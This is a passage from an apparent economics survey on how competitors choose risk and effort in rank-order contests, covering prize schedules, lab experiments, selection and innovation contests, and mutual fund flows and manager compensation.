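Many contests also reward second or third place, and some punish only the person who comes last. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to any prize schedule. As before, equally able contestants can choose any distribution of results with a fixed average and no result below zero. With several prizes, the expected prize must rise in a straight line with the result.

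This condition determines where results bunch together. The more moving up one place is worth, the further apart results near that place must be, so that overtaking the next rival takes a larger improvement. In a convex schedule, where the steps between prizes grow towards the top, the best results are far apart, so the distribution has a long right tail. In a concave schedule, where the largest steps are at the bottom, most results are bunched near the top and a few are very poor.

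The exact distribution is easiest to write by percentile. Let v̄ be the average prize and vL the last prize, and let E(p) be the expected prize of someone who beats each rival with probability p. The result at percentile p is then

Q(p) = x0 · (E(p) − vL)/(v̄ − vL).

For example, suppose four contestants with an average result of 9 compete for prizes of 270, 90, 30 and 10. A contestant with the median result has an even chance of beating each rival, and so has a 1/8 chance of finishing first, 3/8 second, 3/8 third and 1/8 last. The expected prize is 80, which is 70 more than the lowest prize. The average prize is 100, which is 90 more than the lowest, so the median result is 9 × 70/90, or 7. A contestant with the highest possible result is certain to win 270, so that result is 9 × 260/90, or 26.

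If the prizes are 370, 10, 10 and 10, the median falls to 4.5 and the highest result rises to 36. If they are 130, 130, 130 and 10, so the only aim is to avoid coming last, the median is 10.5 and the highest result is 12. Half of all results then lie between 10.5 and 12, and the rest are spread between zero and 10.5. Contestants accept a small chance of a disastrous result to finish slightly above average most of the time.

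Fang and colleagues prove that, for a given number of contestants, winner-take-all prizes produce the most spread-out and most positively skewed results, while contests in which only the last contestant loses produce the least spread-out and most negatively skewed results. Because investors' money goes disproportionately to top-ranked funds, they expect competition for it to encourage positively skewed bets. They expect young fund managers worried about dismissal to prefer negatively skewed bets.

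Making the prizes more equal does not always reduce risk, because risk depends on how much each prize exceeds the prize for last place. Suppose a contest pays 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the organiser moves 0.75 from the first prize to the last, so that it pays 3.25, 3, 2 and 1.75. The gap between first and last has halved, but third place now pays only 0.25 more than last, so contestants have less to lose from a very bad result. The standard deviation of results rises from 58% of the average to 64%.

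For the same reason, a harsher penalty for coming last usually reduces risk, while extending the penalty to more people increases it. If one of four contestants loses and the other three receive equal prizes, the standard deviation of results is 38% of the average. It rises to 70% if two lose and 113% if three lose. Models limited to symmetric gambles predict a sudden jump from no risk to maximum risk once fewer than half the contestants can win. When contestants can also choose the shape of their gambles, results spread out gradually as the number of winners falls, and skewness changes from negative to positive at the halfway point.

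Adding contestants without adding prizes also increases risk, and enlarging a contest does so even when the share of winners stays constant. With two contestants and one winner, results are uniformly distributed between zero and twice the average. With 200 contestants and 100 winners, the same distribution would put the winning threshold almost exactly at the average, and everyone would want to finish either just above it or at zero. That incentive disappears only if few results fall in the middle and most are near zero or near twice the average.

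### The "Winning ways" experiment

Fang and colleagues tested the theory on 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers on a scale from 0 to 50. The markers' values could add up to at most 900, so the average result could not exceed 9. The computer drew one marker at random as the student's result, ranked the results within each group and awarded the prizes.

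Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups under one of seven prize schedules and were paid for one randomly chosen round. After each round they saw the other members' results but not their distributions.

| Prizes, first to last | Standard deviation, predicted | Standard deviation, actual | Skewness, predicted | Skewness, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
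| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 370, 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 370, 370, 370, 10, 10, 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

Both measures fell steadily from the most convex four-player schedule to the most concave, as predicted. Most differences between schedules were statistically significant, but the two concave schedules were hard to tell apart, as were the 270-90-30-10 schedule and the evenly spaced one. Adding two losing contestants to the two-player contest raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2 and the skewness from −0.16 to 0.40.

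The evidence for negative skewness under concave schedules is stronger than the evidence for positive skewness under convex ones. Actual skewness was close to the prediction in both concave contests. It was clearly positive only in the four-player winner-take-all contest, where it was less than half the predicted value. Under the milder convex schedule, it was not significantly different from zero.

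The prediction about enlarging a contest failed. The standard deviation was slightly, but not significantly, lower with six players and three winners than with two players and one winner. Students in the larger contest did place somewhat fewer markers around the average. But in the two-player contest, students put 7% of their markers above 18, the highest result that should occur in equilibrium, which widened that contest's distribution.

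### When weak contestants do not gamble

Fang and Noe (2018) show in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that, contrary to the usual account, weaker competitors may not take the biggest gambles when contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'.

Suppose two contestants compete for one prize, and each is equally likely to be weak, with an average result of 50, or strong, with an average of 200. In equilibrium, weak contestants spread their results evenly between 0 and 100, and strong ones spread theirs evenly between 100 and 300. Weak contestants never beat strong ones, but they win 25% of the time because half their rivals are also weak, and they beat half of those.

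A weak contestant could try to beat strong rivals by copying their distribution of scores. That distribution has an average of 200, so a contestant with an average of 50 could copy it only a quarter of the time and would score zero otherwise. The copied scores would win three-quarters of the time, but the zeros would lose too often to weak rivals, and the overall chance of winning would fall to 19%.

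The weak contestants' standard deviation is therefore about 29, half that of the strong contestants. It is still larger as a share of their average result, so they are cautious only in that they don't try to reach the strong contestants' range.

Fang and Noe call this a concession equilibrium. In a challenge equilibrium, weak contestants take enough risk to sometimes beat strong ones. If strong contestants average only 100 in the example, the two types' results overlap and the weak win a third of the time. With two contestants and equal chances of either type, weak contestants concede only if the strong are at least three times as able.

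Weak contestants are much less likely to concede in a large winner-take-all contest, because a weak contestant who concedes can win only if every rival is also weak. If each contestant is equally likely to be weak or strong, the weak concede only when the strong are at least seven times as able in a field of three, or more than a thousand times as able in a field of ten. If five of the ten win, the threshold falls to about seven times.

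The trailing vice-president in the previous section, by contrast, had only one rival, who was known to be ahead. With no weaker opponent to beat, the vice-president had nothing to gain from protecting a modest result.

Uncertainty about rivals can stop everyone from gambling. Feng and Hobson studied a version of the stopping game with fair bets in which two players start with different random amounts and each knows only their own. If smaller starting amounts are more common than larger ones throughout the range, both players do best to stop immediately. Suppose starting amounts follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100. A player who starts with 50 wins 39% of the time by stopping immediately. Flipping a coin for 100 or nothing would lower that to 32%, because fewer rivals start between 50 and 100 than below 50. If larger starting amounts are more common instead, both players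 gamble until their results are uniformly distributed.

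## Effort, selection and contest rules when competitors can gamble

In the models so far, competitors choose either how hard to work or how much risk to take. Hvide (2002) lets them choose both. Two equally able workers first decide how risky their work will be. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how hard to work.

### Why equal workers both gamble

The model is solved backwards, starting with the second stage. In that stage, the two workers' effort depends only on the combined spread of their luck. This spread is the same for both, so they work equally hard and each wins half the time. If either worker has taken more risk, close finishes are rarer, so both work less.

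In the first stage, taking more risk leaves a worker's chance of winning at one half and lowers the cost of the effort that follows, so each worker takes as much risk as possible.

In the earlier example of two vice-presidents, the winner gets about $189,000 and the loser about $11,000. Suppose each vice-president can choose a spread of $50,000 or $200,000.

| Spreads chosen | Effort of each | Cost of effort to each | Expected net reward |
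|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 1.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One 0.5, one 2 | 0.34 | $5,900 | $94,100 |
| Both 2 | 0.25 | $3,100 | $96,900 |

Whatever the rival does, the riskier choice is better. The firm ends up paying each worker $100,000 on average for $25,000 of output.

Lazear and Rosen overlooked this effect on effort when they dismissed the choice of risk in their footnote, though a change in σ doesn't alter anyone's chance of winning when efforts are equal.

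If risk has an upper limit, the firm can still restore effort by widening the prize spread. With a limit of 2, the spread would have to rise to about $709,000, which means the loser would pay the firm about $255,000. With no limit, no prize spread is wide enough to restore effort, which falls towards zero.

The argument also depends on the workers seeing each other's risk before they choose their effort. Suppose both have chosen a spread of 2 and an effort of 0.25, and one secretly returns to a spread of 0.5 and raises effort to 0.34. That worker's chance of winning rises to 51.8%. The increase is worth about $3,200, and the extra effort costs about $2,800. Maximum risk for both is therefore no longer an equilibrium when risk is hidden.

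The form of the risk also matters. In *Endogenous technology choice in contests* (2026), players choose between an old technology with a certain return on effort and a new one whose return is uncertain but the same on average. In equilibrium, only some players adopt the new technology.

Nieken (2010) tested Hvide's prediction in the laboratory. Participants were paired, and each chose a low or high variance and then how much effort to make. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) report in *Grind or Gamble?* that Nieken's participants did work less when they had chosen the high variance, but that about half were still choosing the low variance after 27 rounds. They also report that participants seemed to adjust their effort only to their own risk, not to their rival's.

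### The "Grind or Gamble?" experiment

Andersson and colleagues tested in an experiment whether prizes can control effort and risk at the same time. They divided 237 people at the University of Copenhagen into groups of three. In each round, every participant bought between 0 and 30 units of effort, which raised their score by that amount, and between 0 and 30 units of extra spread. The computer then added to each score a random number drawn evenly from a range of plus or minus 50, widened by the spread the participant had bought. Each unit of effort or spread cost more money than the one before.

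The instructions compared the task to firing an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward made every shot land farther away, while lengthening the barrel made both very long and very short shots more likely.

Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schedules, all with a total of 360 Danish crowns (about $61).

| Prizes, first to last | Effort, predicted | Effort, actual | Extra spread, predicted | Extra spread, actual |
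|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

The predictions for spread follow from how risk changes a player's chances of finishing in each place. Among three equal players, one who takes a little more symmetric risk becomes more likely to finish first, more likely by the same amount to finish last, and less likely to finish second. The extra risk therefore raises that player's expected prize only if the first and last prizes add up to more than twice the second prize. Only the winner-take-all schedule meets this condition. Gilpatric (2009), whose theory Andersson and colleagues were testing, had shown that under certain assumptions, three prize levels are enough to produce any combination of effort and risk when extra risk is costly.

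Participants bought the most spread under winner-take-all, and the differences from the other schedules were statistically significant but small. The range of luck was about plus or minus 55.5 under winner-take-all and 53.8 when only the last player lost. Winner-take-all also did not produce the extra effort that would have justified it, since effort was practically the same under three of the four schedules.

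Andersson and colleagues concluded that punishing only the last player worked best, because it combined fairly high effort with low spread and the most similar behaviour within groups. However, they had no treatment in which participants could buy effort but not spread, so they could not tell whether gambling made winner-take-all perform badly.

People who bought more effort also tended to buy more spread (correlation 0.29), so an employer who dismisses the gamblers may lose some of the hardest workers.

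### Overconfident players

Jacober and Santos-Pinto's *Less Risk, More Effort* shows that overconfident players may gamble less in a tournament. In its version of Hvide's model, two equally able players each overestimate their own output by an amount λ, so each believes they are ahead. Like a real leader, a player who is sure of a large advantage doesn't want luck to decide the result.

In their numerical example, players choose between luck with a standard deviation of 2 and luck with a standard deviation of 4. If λ is below about 0.93, both choose the higher risk because it saves effort, as accurate players would. If λ is above about 0.96, both can settle on the lower risk. Results then depend more on effort, so effort jumps from about 0.74 to 1.38, compared with 0.75 for accurate players. As λ grows further, the players feel so secure that they reduce their effort, and beyond about 3.3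 they work less than accurate players would.

When both players are moderately overconfident, the organiser gets more work and less risk-taking for the same prizes. The players are worse off because they work harder but each still wins only half the time. When only one player is overconfident, that player works less and wins less often than the rival, whose beliefs are accurate.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto state that the same equilibria hold when players choose risk and effort at the same time. This cannot be right for accurate players, because either could gain by secretly changing risk and then adjusting effort, as in the example above. Their result is most reliable where competitors can see each other's strategy, as when Formula 1 teams reveal their engine and aerodynamic designs in pre-season testing.

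### When luck decides, weaker competitors win more often

Firms also use contests to find out who is best. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, studied how gambling affects this selection. They left out effort and measured how often a strong contestant wins.

In their model, a contestant who plays safe gets a moderate result, and a strong contestant's safe result beats a weak one's. A gamble produces either the best possible result or the worst. In their main example, half of all contestants are strong, and the gamble succeeds 25% of the time for strong contestants and 20% for weak ones. Contestants don't know how strong their rivals are.

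With two contestants, everyone plays safe. A weak contestant who plays safe wins 25% of the time, when the rival is also weak and the tie goes their way, but would win only 20% of the time by gambling. A strong contestant therefore wins whenever at least one of the two is strong, which is 75% of the time.

With three contestants, a weak one would win only 8% of the time if everyone played safe, so weak contestants start to gamble. At least one of the three is strong 87.5% of the time, but a strong contestant wins only about 67% of the time. In a very large field, everyone gambles, and the winner is certain to have the best possible result but is strong only 56% of the time, hardly better than a random choice.

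Improving the pool of contestants can also make a strong winner less likely. If the share of strong contestants in the two-person contest rises from 50% to 60%, weak contestants are less likely to meet another weak one, so they start to gamble. The chance that a strong contestant wins falls slightly, from 75% to 74.4%. It would have risen to 84% if everyone had continued to play safe.

These are examples of what can happen, and stronger or larger fields often do produce better winners. But the effect does not depend on having only two possible gambles. Hvide and Kristiansen also found it in simulations with normally distributed results and three levels of ability, where it was contestants of middling ability who switched to the risky strategy as competition grew.

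They also tried a model with normally distributed luck and no limit on risk, in which weak contestants gambled so heavily that the winner was no better, on average, than someone picked at random.

### Limiting entry

An organiser who wants to find a strong competitor may therefore do better with a shortlist. In Hvide and Kristiansen's example, cutting the field from three to two raises the chance of a strong winner by about 8 percentage points.

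The shortlist may leave out a strong contestant. It lowers the chance that the field contains at least one strong contestant from 87.5% to 75%, so it would have made selection worse if nobody had been gambling. The organiser therefore has to know that the weaker contestants would gamble in the larger field and stop in the smaller one.

Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, make a related case for lower standards, meaning more winners. In the earlier example with ten contestants, having five winners instead of one was enough to stop weak contestants from challenging rivals eight times as able. The firm then never promotes a weak contestant ahead of a strong one, but it has to promote five people, so some will be weak whenever fewer than five are strong.

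### Rewarding the result closest to a benchmark

Hvide proposed instead giving the larger prize to the worker whose output is closest to a benchmark fixed in advance. If the benchmark is slightly above normal output, more effort still brings a worker closer to it, but an extremely high output overshoots it.

If both workers put in the same effort, any finite benchmark above their average output gives the more cautious one a better chance of winning. A worker who takes no risk wins whenever the rival falls below that average, which happens half the time, and also whenever the rival overshoots the benchmark by a wide enough margin.

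The benchmark weakens the incentive to work, however. With normally distributed luck, the return to extra effort is the usual return multiplied by

2Φ(a√2/σ) − 1,

where a is the distance from average output up to the benchmark. In the example with σ = 0.5 and average output of $100,000, a benchmark of $150,000 preserves 84% of the incentive, so the firm needs a prize spread of about $210,000 instead of $177,000. A benchmark of $125,000 preserves only 52%, and the spread has to be about $340,000. A benchmark equal to average output gives nobody a reason to work harder.

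With the benchmark at $150,000, a worker who quadruples their risk wins only 22% of the time at equal effort. The lost chance of winning the prize is worth about $59,000, more than the total $50,000 cost of effort.

The scheme has other drawbacks. The firm has to know roughly how much people can produce and be willing to pass over an outstanding result for an average one. Hvide and Kristiansen point out that when a middling result wins, people have a reason to discard some of their output, and fund managers, for example, might inflate their trading costs. A fixed benchmark also brings back the effect of common shocks, which ranking removes. If the regional economy booms and both salespeople pass the benchmark, the one who sold less wins.

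### Paying several ranks

More equal prizes reduce gambling without penalizing good results. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) worked out how best to divide a fixed prize fund in Seel and Strack's stopping game.

The answer depends on which result the organiser cares about. The table shows some values from their formula for ten players who each start with 100 chips and make fair bets. Everyone above a cut-off rank shares the prize fund equally.

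| Who shares the prize | Best result | Second-best result | Fifth-best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 526 | 263 | 22 |
| Top two | 395 | 271 | 46 |
| Top five | 198 | 190 | 117 |
| Top seven | 143 | 142 | 126 |
| Top nine | 111 | 111 | 110 |

An organiser who wants the highest possible best result should give the whole prize to the winner. To maximise the second-best result, which sets the price in some auctions, the organiser should have the top two share the prize. The fifth-best result is highest when the top seven share the prize, rather than the top five, because with only five winners too many players still take gambles that leave them with very little.

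Suppose three players start with 100 chips each and bet one chip at a time. If the bets are fair, the players finish with 100 chips on average, however the prizes are divided. If the bets lose money on average, flatter prizes raise the average result because players stop sooner. With a house edge of 1%, for example, players finish with about 81 chips on average if the winner takes everything and about 94 if the top two share the prize. If the bets are profitable on average, winner-take-all gives the highest average result because it keeps people playing.

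Winner-take-all raises the best result the most, even when the odds are bad. In the three-player example, the best result averages about 121 chips, compared with 113 when two players share the prize. Sharing the prize lowers the best result by about 8 chips but raises the average result by 13 chips per player.

Players in this model don't choose how hard to work, so it cannot tell an organiser whether flatter prizes reduce effort.

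### Effort that does not depend on how prizes are divided

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, added effort to this kind of contest. Each contestant chooses an effort level and can then add any fair gamble, as long as output cannot fall below zero. Suppose two workers compete for a $200,000 prize, the loser gets nothing, and effort μ again costs μ²/2 in units of $100,000. In equilibrium, both choose the efficient effort level, 1, and gamble so that each worker's output is equally likely to be anything from zero to $200,000.

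The floor at zero limits gambling, as it did in the casino tournament, so effort doesn't collapse as it does in Hvide's model. Only more effort can make a very high result more likely without also making a very low one more likely.

In equilibrium, as in the pure gambling contests of the previous section, the expected prize rises in a straight line with output. If the last prize is zero, the slope of the line is the average prize divided by average output. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in a later draft of the same paper, use this to show that how the fund is divided among the other ranks has no effect on effort, provided each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. Each contestant chooses the effort level x at which

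x · C'(x) = total prizes / number of contestants.

If four workers compete for $400,000, each chooses an effort of 1 whether the winner takes everything or the top three share it equally. If $50,000 of that total goes to last place, effort falls to about 0.71, because a worker who produces nothing still receives that prize.

"Grind or Gamble?" found a similar pattern. Effort was almost the same under three very different prize schedules, whose last prizes were 0, 0 and 30 crowns, and clearly lower when the last prize was 90. The experiment let competitors add only symmetric risk, at a cost, so it did not test this theory.

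An organiser who dislikes unpredictable results can therefore share the prizes more equally without reducing effort. This is no longer true if the marginal cost of effort falls as competitors do more, for example after they have learned a new skill. In the 2025 version of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim and colleagues prove that winner-take-all produces at least as much effort as any other schedule, whether that cost rises, falls, or changes direction once.

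The proof is based on the cost of producing an uncertain output. Suppose a contestant wants an even chance of a low or a high result. If the marginal cost of effort rises with effort, the least costly method is to work steadily and gamble on the result. If it falls, the least costly method is to choose at random between working very little and working very hard. Contestants always pick the less costly method, so very high outputs never become disproportionately costly, which is the only condition under which more unequal prizes discourage effort.

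Kim and colleagues also show that letting contestants gamble can increase effort. If output depended only on effort, contestants would have to vary their effort unpredictably to keep rivals from narrowly beating them, which is wasteful when the marginal cost of effort rises. Gambling makes results unpredictable while contestants work steadily. With quadratic costs and a single prize, average effort is higher with gambling than without it in contests with six or more contestants.

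### A floor on losses

If the floor under output limits gambling, raising it should increase effort, and the 2022 paper confirms that it does. The table continues the example with two workers and a $200,000 prize. A negative floor means a worker's project can lose the firm money.

| Lowest output allowed | Effort of each | Expected net reward |
|---|---|---|
| −$1,000,000 | 0.10 | $99,500 |
| −$100,000 | 0.62 | $80,900 |
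| $0 | 1.00 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | 1.28 | $18,000 |
| $71,000 | 1.41 | $0 |

Hvide found that effort approaches zero as the floor disappears. At the other extreme, a floor of about $71,000 makes people work so hard that they gain nothing from taking part. Their effort then exceeds the efficient level of 1, so an employer who has to compete for workers would not want a floor above zero in this example.

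A firm might enforce a floor by closing a trader's position once losses reach a limit. It then has to monitor results continually, which is expensive, and it will sometimes close a position that would have recovered.

A minimum standard for winning the prize has the opposite effect. Suppose the firm promotes nobody whose output is below $100,000 but doesn't prevent output from falling below that level. Just missing the standard is then no better than producing nothing, so workers gamble to avoid outputs in between. Effort falls from 1 to about 0.89. Each worker produces nothing 45% of the time, and in 20% of contests nobody qualifies for the prize.

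### Hiding interim ranks

An organiser can also keep the standings secret until the end. Competitors who don't know their position have no special reason to gamble when behind or play safe when ahead.

Secrecy can also lower the cost of effort. Suppose two workers are halfway through a contest, and the difference in their luck has a spread of 1 in each half. Suppose also that each chooses an effort of 1 in the second half if the standings are public and the race is level. With quadratic costs, effort falls to 0.61 if the gap is 1 and to 0.14 if it is 2, and it averages 0.71 across all the gaps that luck might produce. If the standings are secret, both workers always choose 0.71. The average effort is the same, but its average cost is 13% lower because nobody has to work exceptionally hard in close races.

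However, secrecy removes only the gambling that comes from being ahead or behind. The players in Seel and Strack's game never see each other's piles, yet they still take bets that lose on average because of how the prizes are structured. Hiding ranks may also achieve little when people can judge their own results, since a vice-president whose main product has just failed can guess that they are behind. It also deprives overconfident competitors of information that might have corrected their mistake. A later section covers the evidence on how people behave when they can see the standings.

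### Innovation contests

All these rules treat extreme results as a problem, but a sponsor looking for a new design may want them, because it uses only the best entry and can ignore the failures. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to choose a locomotive design. Kim and colleagues cite the trials as a contest in which entrants chose their own risk. *Cycloped*, powered by a horse, was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was a radical design that could have been exceptionally powerful or failed completely. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won.

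The case for limiting entry is also weaker for such a sponsor. In a larger field, each entrant has a smaller chance of winning and so works less, but the sponsor sees a more varied set of solutions. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, found that the benefit of variety can outweigh the loss of effort. They also proposed making the award depend on the quality of the winning solution, which restores some of the lost effort.

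Whether a larger field produces a better winning entry depends on how uncertain the results are. Suppose each person's result is their effort plus normally distributed luck, and raising the number of entrants from two to ten reduces each person's effort from 1 to 0.45. The expected best of ten draws of luck is about 0.97 standard deviations higher than the expected best of two, so the larger field does better if the standard deviation is more than about 0.56. Two entrants are better for a routine problem, where luck has little effect on results.

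If entrants can choose their gambles freely, as in Kim and colleagues' model, the larger field does better still. With a single $200,000 prize, increasing the field from two contestants to ten reduces average output from $100,000 to about $45,000 but raises the expected best output from $133,000 to about $235,000.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests run by TopCoder, a company that sets programming problems for online competitors. Adding competitors reduced effort, as judged by the quality of the solutions, but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. They treated a problem as more uncertain if solving it drew on several areas of knowledge. The loss of effort dominated for less uncertain problems, but for more uncertain ones the greater chance of an exceptional solution outweighed it,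 and larger fields produced better winning solutions.

This is evidence about the value of many different attempts. It doesn't show that programmers deliberately took more risk when they had more rivals, because the data cover the quality of their solutions but not the alternatives they rejected.

Some sponsors need a good competitor as well as a good entry. Hvide and Kristiansen give the example of research contests in which the winning firm also receives the production contract. A weak firm may win with a lucky design and then manufacture it badly. Such a sponsor may still want to restrict the field, even though the winning design would probably be less impressive.

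## How investor flows and manager contracts reward fund rank

Mutual funds pool savers' money and invest it in shares or bonds. Unlike in the contests described so far, nobody sets prizes for them. The company that runs a fund charges a yearly fee, usually a fixed percentage of the fund's assets, so it earns more when savers put more money in. If savers send most of their new money to last year's best funds and are slow to leave the worst, the company gains more from a very good year than it loses from a very bad one, so its income is convex in rank.

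### How new money follows past returns

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 US stock funds from 1971 to 1990. Each year they ranked every fund's return against those of funds with the same objective, such as aggressive growth. They then measured the new money each fund attracted the following year as a percentage of its assets, excluding growth from the fund's own investments.

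Moving up five percentiles within the top fifth, say from the 85th to the 90th, brought in extra money worth 8.4% of the fund's assets. The same move elsewhere in the ranking brought in between nothing and 1.4%, and rank made virtually no difference within the bottom fifth. The pattern was similar when Sirri and Tufano ranked funds on three or five years of returns, or adjusted the returns for market risk, but the most recent year mattered most.

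Most of their data came from funds still open in 1990, which could hide heavy withdrawals from funds that had failed. But for 1987 to 1990, they also had records of 58 funds that had closed. Even when they assumed that investors withdrew all their money from each of these funds in its final year, they found only a weak link between rank and flows among the poorest performers.

Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated the relation between returns and investor flows for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992, without assuming its shape. They also found that the relation was curved, in a way that meant a fund company could gain from either more risk or less, depending on the fund's return so far that year.

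Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern at the top in more recent data, using 58,419 yearly observations of US share funds in 12 categories from 1999 to 2022. New money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year, and inflows rose most steeply within the top fifth.

Published ratings also affect where investors put their money. The research firm Morningstar rates funds from one to five stars on their past performance relative to similar funds. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Reuter and Zitzewitz, which found that five-star funds attract substantially more money than four-star funds. Funds just above and below the cut-off may have almost identical records, so a tiny improvement can be worth a lot to the fund company.

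### Why investors are slow to leave poor funds

Investors chased the best funds more than they left the worst, though they had a stronger reason to do the reverse. Research available to Sirri and Tufano suggested that the worst funds tended to stay bad, while the evidence that good funds stayed good was mixed.

Sirri and Tufano explain this by the time and effort it takes to compare funds. The average account in 1994 held about $17,000, roughly the price of a new car, and they thought savers chose funds much as they chose cars, with help from advertising, salespeople and magazine columns. High returns attracted the most new money at funds with high fees, and they took high fees as a sign of heavy marketing.

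Withdrawals are also limited because only existing investors can leave a failing fund, while anyone can buy into a successful one. Lynch and Musto (2003), in *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns*, suggest another reason. Fund companies abandon strategies that have done badly, so a bad year predicts a fund's future less well than a good year does, and investors may be right to pay less attention to it.

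### How volatility can raise a company's fees

Suppose two companies each run a $1 billion fund, one steady and one volatile, and charge 1% a year. In a year when the typical fund returns 8%, the steady fund does the same and finishes in the middle of the ranking. The volatile fund has the same average return, but it has an even chance of gaining 20%, which would put it at the 90th percentile, or losing 4%, which would put it at the 10th.

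Sirri and Tufano's estimates imply that, compared with a fund ranked at the 10th percentile, a fund at the 50th attracts about 5 percentage points more new money as a share of its assets, and a fund at the 90th about 26 points more. The table assumes that a fund at the 10th percentile attracts no new money, and it ignores investment returns in the second year.

| $ million | Steady fund | Volatile fund, good year | Volatile fund, bad year | Volatile fund, average |
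|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets after one year | 1,080 | 1,200 | 960 | 1,080 |
| New money in the second year | 54 | 312 | 0 | 156 |
| Assets after two years | 1,134 | 1,512 | 960 | 1,236 |
| Fee at 1% | 11.3 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 12.4 |

The volatile fund's company can expect about $1 million more in fees, although its investors earn no more on average. Sirri and Tufano compared this kind of income to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share price rises far enough and can let the option lapse if it doesn't.

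Savers may dislike volatility for its own sake, which would reduce the advantage. In Sirri and Tufano's data, an increase of one percentage point in the standard deviation of monthly returns was associated with about 1% less new money, though the estimate was only marginally significant. The volatile fund's extra risk would raise its standard deviation from the average of 5% to about 6%, costing the company roughly $0.1 million of its $1 million gain.

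### The dispute over convexity

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the curve comes from how researchers measure flows. In their view, each fund's flows rise in a straight line with performance, but the line is much steeper for young, small funds than for old or large ones. Combining both kinds in one sample can then produce a curve.

For example, suppose new money rises steadily with rank, from zero to 10% of assets for large funds and from zero to 40% for small ones. If small funds make up a tenth of funds at the bottom and in the middle of the ranking but half at the top, the average inflow is zero at the bottom, 6.5% in the middle and 25% at the top.

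Spiegel and Zhang instead measured the change in each fund's share of the whole market's assets, and found that it rises in a straight line with performance. If they are right, volatility benefits the company much less. In the two-fund example, a straight line from zero at the 10th percentile to 26% at the 90th would give the steady fund 13% in new money. Its company would then expect a fee of $12.2 million, almost as much as the volatile fund's $12.4 million.

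Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, repeated the analysis with data on the amounts that savers paid in and withdrew each month from 2000 to 2013. Most earlier researchers had only estimated flows from changes in fund size. Yadav and Covachev found a curve even when they used the market-share measure. With the usual percentage measure, they also found it in every year of the sample, and both among young, small funds and among the rest.

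They also argue that the two measures must agree because one is a linear function of the other. This is less convincing because the conversion depends on fund size, and Spiegel and Zhang were worried about differences between small and large funds. The separate results for the two groups are a better answer to their concern.

Yadav and Covachev's curve differs from Sirri and Tufano's. It is steep in both the top and bottom thirds of the ranking and flatter in between, because savers buy heavily into the best funds and also withdraw from the worst. Yadav and Covachev note that this shape is closer to the one Chevalier and Ellison found. With this curve, more risk would raise the average inflow of a fund on the border of the top third but lower that of a fund on the border of the bottom third. In the two-fund example, the volatile fund's advantage would disappear if it lost 21% of its assets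 to withdrawals after finishing at the 10th percentile.

### How companies pay portfolio managers

Flows reward the company, but a portfolio manager with a separate contract picks the shares. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan point out in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts* that under US law, a company's fee can include a bonus for good performance only if it also includes a matching penalty for bad performance. Managers' contracts have no such rule. A typical manager earns a bonus for beating a benchmark, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and pays no penalty for falling short.

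Little was known about these contracts until 2005, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring funds to describe how they pay their managers. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2018), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected the descriptions for more than 4,500 funds from 2006 to 2011. Almost all the funds paid a variable bonus as well as a salary.

| Feature of the manager's pay | Share of funds |
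|---|---|
| Bonus depends on the fund's investment performance | 79.0% |
| Bonus depends on the company's overall profit | About half |
| Bonus explicitly depends on the fund's assets | 19.6% |
| Some pay is deferred | Almost 30% |

The bonuses can be large. Among funds that gave figures, about 70% allowed a maximum bonus at least equal to the manager's salary, and 35% allowed more than twice the salary. But funds did not have to disclose what they actually paid, so the survey can't show how much a manager gains from each extra point of return.

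Companies measured performance over periods of three months to ten years, with an average of three years. A long period gives a manager less reason to gamble near the end of any one year. But Lee and colleagues found that well over 90% of the contracts also based a significant part of the bonus on a single year's performance.

Only a fifth of the funds mentioned assets as a basis for the bonus, but about half of the managers shared in the company's profit, which depends on the assets it manages. This also gave them a stake in attracting new money. *Common Fund Flows* (2021) cites research on Swedish data by Ibert and colleagues, which found that managers of larger funds earn more.

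Managers also compete for prizes within their own company. *Tournaments in Mutual Fund Families* (Kempf and Ruenzi, 2004) describes how companies with several funds decide, typically at the end of the year, which managers to promote and which funds to advertise. Only a few managers can win, and a manager in the middle may do no better than one at the bottom. This resembles the contest between vice-presidents that Lazear and Rosen described, except that advertising also brings in money, which may raise the winner's pay again.

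### Benchmarks and peers

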